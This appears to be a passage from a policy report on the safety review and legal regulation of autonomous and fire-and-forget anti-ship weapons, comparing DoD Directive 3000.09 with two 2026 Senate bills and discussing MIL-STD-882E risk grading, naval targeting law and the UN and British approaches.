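One proposed use of AI is to verify target data by comparing them across several platforms. Aboard a warship, this could help catch misidentification, for instance by flagging a contact that one ship had labelled a missile and another a friendly jet. But the platforms may share a source. If a frigate and a destroyer both received a track from the same helicopter, software that counted them as independent sources would make a wrong label look more reliable.

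Admiral Caudle's "Delegated Autonomy Levels" for the Navy address a different problem, namely what a unit may do without waiting for headquarters. Tying the levels to a unit's ability to understand its surroundings is sensible. It would be safer still if a boat's permissions shrank when its sensors degraded or it entered busy water. He has not said publicly whether the levels work this way. The directive would apply either way, so a level that let a boat attack new ships by itself would need senior approval or a waiver.

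### Two bills in the Senate

Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2026 would put parts of the Pentagon's policy into law. Their published texts show only that each was introduced and sent to a committee, so they are not evidence of a rule in force.

The first comes from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026), and the second from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026).

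| | Directive 3000.09 | Kelly | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a weapon before fielding | Three senior officials | The director of operational testing | The under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Which weapons | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Weapons that can choose and attack targets without human supervision | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities outside a list of exceptions |
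| When the check must be repeated | After a substantial change | Retesting after a significant software update or change of environment | After three years |
| Central record of incidents | Not required | Required, including near misses | Not required |

Kelly's chosen reviewer, the director of operational testing, has the advantage of not developing the weapons. However, the director's office would need enough people, and the defence secretary ordered deep cuts to its staff in 2025. The bill also requires tests in which an independent team jams, deceives and disconnects the weapon.

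Two qualifiers weaken its design rules. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it "when appropriate given system design", and all the design rules apply only as far as practicable. A manufacturer could argue that stopping a fire-and-forget missile is not appropriate to its design. The rule would then not reduce the risk of a seeker selecting the wrong ship.

The incident record may be the bill's most useful part. It would be modelled on aviation safety reporting and would include cases in which a weapon selected the wrong target but did not fire. Operators could also report concerns without fear of reprisal. The public accident record lacks such near misses, and the Danish navy might have benefited from a similar system before 1982. But the bill's record would cover only autonomous weapons and AI, so it might not include an ordinary missile that a crew nearly launched during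 a drill. Congress would hear about the trends in classified briefings.

Coons and Reed want the Pentagon to use autonomy as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Their bill separates weapons whose failure would pose little or no risk to life from those whose failure would pose a moderate or high risk. An anti-ship missile would surely be in the second group, but the bill applies the same review to both. The three-year limit could matter more, because it would require a new check even if nobody had reported a change. It would also apply to weapons that had been exempt under the directive, unless the bill's own exceptions covered them.

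One exception is based on the argument that weapons should be judged by results. The defence secretary could field a weapon that nobody monitors continuously, after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. Congress's defence committees would have 30 days to object. The principle is reasonable, but the secretary would need error rates for both kinds of weapon in similar traffic, and LRASM's public test record is not enough to calculate one.

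### Weapon safety review in the US Navy

A separate process deals with weapons that go off by accident. The US Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after the fire on the aircraft carrier Forrestal in July 1967. A power surge launched a rocket from a parked fighter into other aircraft on the deck, and the fire and explosions killed 134 people. The crew had been connecting the rockets' firing cables earlier than the rules allowed, to save time before take-off. Similarly, the Jin Jiang's crew later connected live missiles for an inspection.

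The board examines a weapon's safety evidence and recommends what the programme should fix before the weapon goes to sea. The method comes from Military Standard 882E, the edition that the Department of Defense cites in its directive. Engineers list the hazards, grade each one, reduce the risk, check that the measures work and record who accepts the remaining risk.

Each hazard gets two grades. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, which includes any accident that could kill someone. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, with a further grade for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A table gives the risk level for each pair of grades as low, medium, serious or high.

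The grades depend heavily on the analysis behind them, as the earlier example of a frigate rehearsing attacks with live missiles shows. The table is based on an assumed 600 such drills over the launcher's life and on the sample probability scale in the standard's appendix. An unintended launch could kill people, so its severity is catastrophic in every row.

| Assumption about the barriers | Risk per drill | Risk over 600 drills | Probability grade | Risk |
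|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent barriers, ignoring the console's mode | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1.7 million | Improbable | Medium |
| The same barriers, including the wrong mode | 1 in 10,000 | 6% | Probable | High |
| A fourth barrier that crews often forget when the mode is wrong | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | Occasional | High |
| A fourth barrier that is fully independent | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 17,000 | Remote | Serious |

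The grade also decides who may accept the risk. Under the Pentagon's engineering rules of 2020, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, a more senior programme executive must accept a serious one, and only the head of acquisition for the service can accept a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the people who will use the weapon must also agree, but nobody represents the neutral sailors who might be hit. An analyst who overlooked the console's mode would therefore make the launcher look safer and keep the decision away from the people best placed to question it.

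The standard ranks safeguards in a sensible order. Designers should first try to remove the hazard, then reduce it through the design, then add devices such as interlocks, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. After the 2016 accident, Taiwan's navy quickly issued the missing drill instructions, which fall in the last group, and promised a redesign, which ranks nearer the top.

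A reviewer of an interlock would want drawings, an analysis of how it can fail, and tests with deliberate faults. Reading the manual is not enough, since the Danish Harpoon manual wrongly said that a missile could not launch without the key. Showing by testing alone that an interlock fails less than once in a million demands would take about three million tests without a failure, so the case for its safety has to rest mainly on the design.

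The standard treats software differently because nobody can reliably estimate how often a program will fail. Engineers grade it by how much control it has over the hazard and how severe the accident could be. If software can cause a death and nobody has a chance to intervene, the engineers must examine its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run detailed safety tests. A fire-and-forget missile's recognition software seems to belong in this group if the reviewers list hitting a neutral ship as a hazard. But reading the code of a trained recognition program reveals little about which ferries it will mistake for warships, because that depends mostly on its training. The reviewers would need test results for each type of ship.

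A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the system. It does not cover anti-ship missiles. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable, but the exception for new risks is important because a system that was safe on an isolated base could be dangerous on a cruiser with helicopters landing. A good reviewer would treat that move as a material change.

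### The law on ships beyond the horizon

Naval law starts from the difference between warships and merchant ships. The San Remo Manual of 1994, which lawyers and naval experts wrote as a restatement of the law, treats enemy warships as lawful targets. A merchant ship is protected unless its use makes it a military objective, for example because it carries troops or sails in a convoy escorted by enemy warships. The Newport Manual of 2023, by scholars working with the US Naval War College, starts from the same distinction. Neither manual is a treaty, but navies and their lawyers use such texts to work out what the law requires.

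The Atlantic Conveyor was probably a lawful target because it was carrying helicopters and stores for the British force. A missile can therefore hit the wrong ship and still hit a lawful target, although the attackers should have assessed the ship before firing. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the Moonlight was a lawful target.

The San Remo Manual allows missiles that reach beyond the horizon, provided their users follow the ordinary rules on distinguishing targets. Planners and commanders must take all feasible steps to find out whether civilian ships are in the area, and choose weapons and methods that limit the harm to them. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The US Navy's legal handbook for commanders also requires the missile to have sensors, or receive outside targeting data, good enough to tell targets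 apart effectively.

These rules apply when a commander fires on an old sighting. A commander with a spare helicopter and plenty of time may have a duty to take another look before firing into a shipping lane. But the law sets no maximum age for a sighting, and lawyers judge the decision by what the commander knew or could reasonably have found out. If a careful commander fires and the seeker picks the wrong target, the commander may have broken no rule. The duty to cancel an attack also has little effect after launch if nobody can recall the missile.

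The San Remo Manual has a firmer rule for torpedoes, which must sink or become harmless once they have finished their run. It has no equivalent rule for missiles, although such a rule might have protected the Moonlight.

The law on choosing targets in war also does not cover exercises. It did not apply to the Jagvivek and the Konarak, which were hit during practice firings, outside any fighting between the countries involved. The relevant rules were the navies' own rules for clearing the range.

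### The UN talks and British policy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so one state can block an agreement. In 2025, a group of government experts discussed a draft text that included limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an attack. Such limits would address the hazard of a wide search better than a general demand for human control.

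Just Security wrote in July 2026 that the talks had made modest progress but missed their main aims, partly because states disagree about what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The experts' report was due to go to the convention's review conference, planned for November 2026. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Such a ban might not affect anti-ship missiles, because states that call their missiles semi-autonomous could say it did not cover those missiles.

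The Royal Navy follows the British defence ministry's 2022 policy on AI, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. Setting limits suits a fire-and-forget missile, since no one can supervise it after launch. People then decide before launch where the missile may search, for how long and for which ships. The policy gives no figures for these limits.
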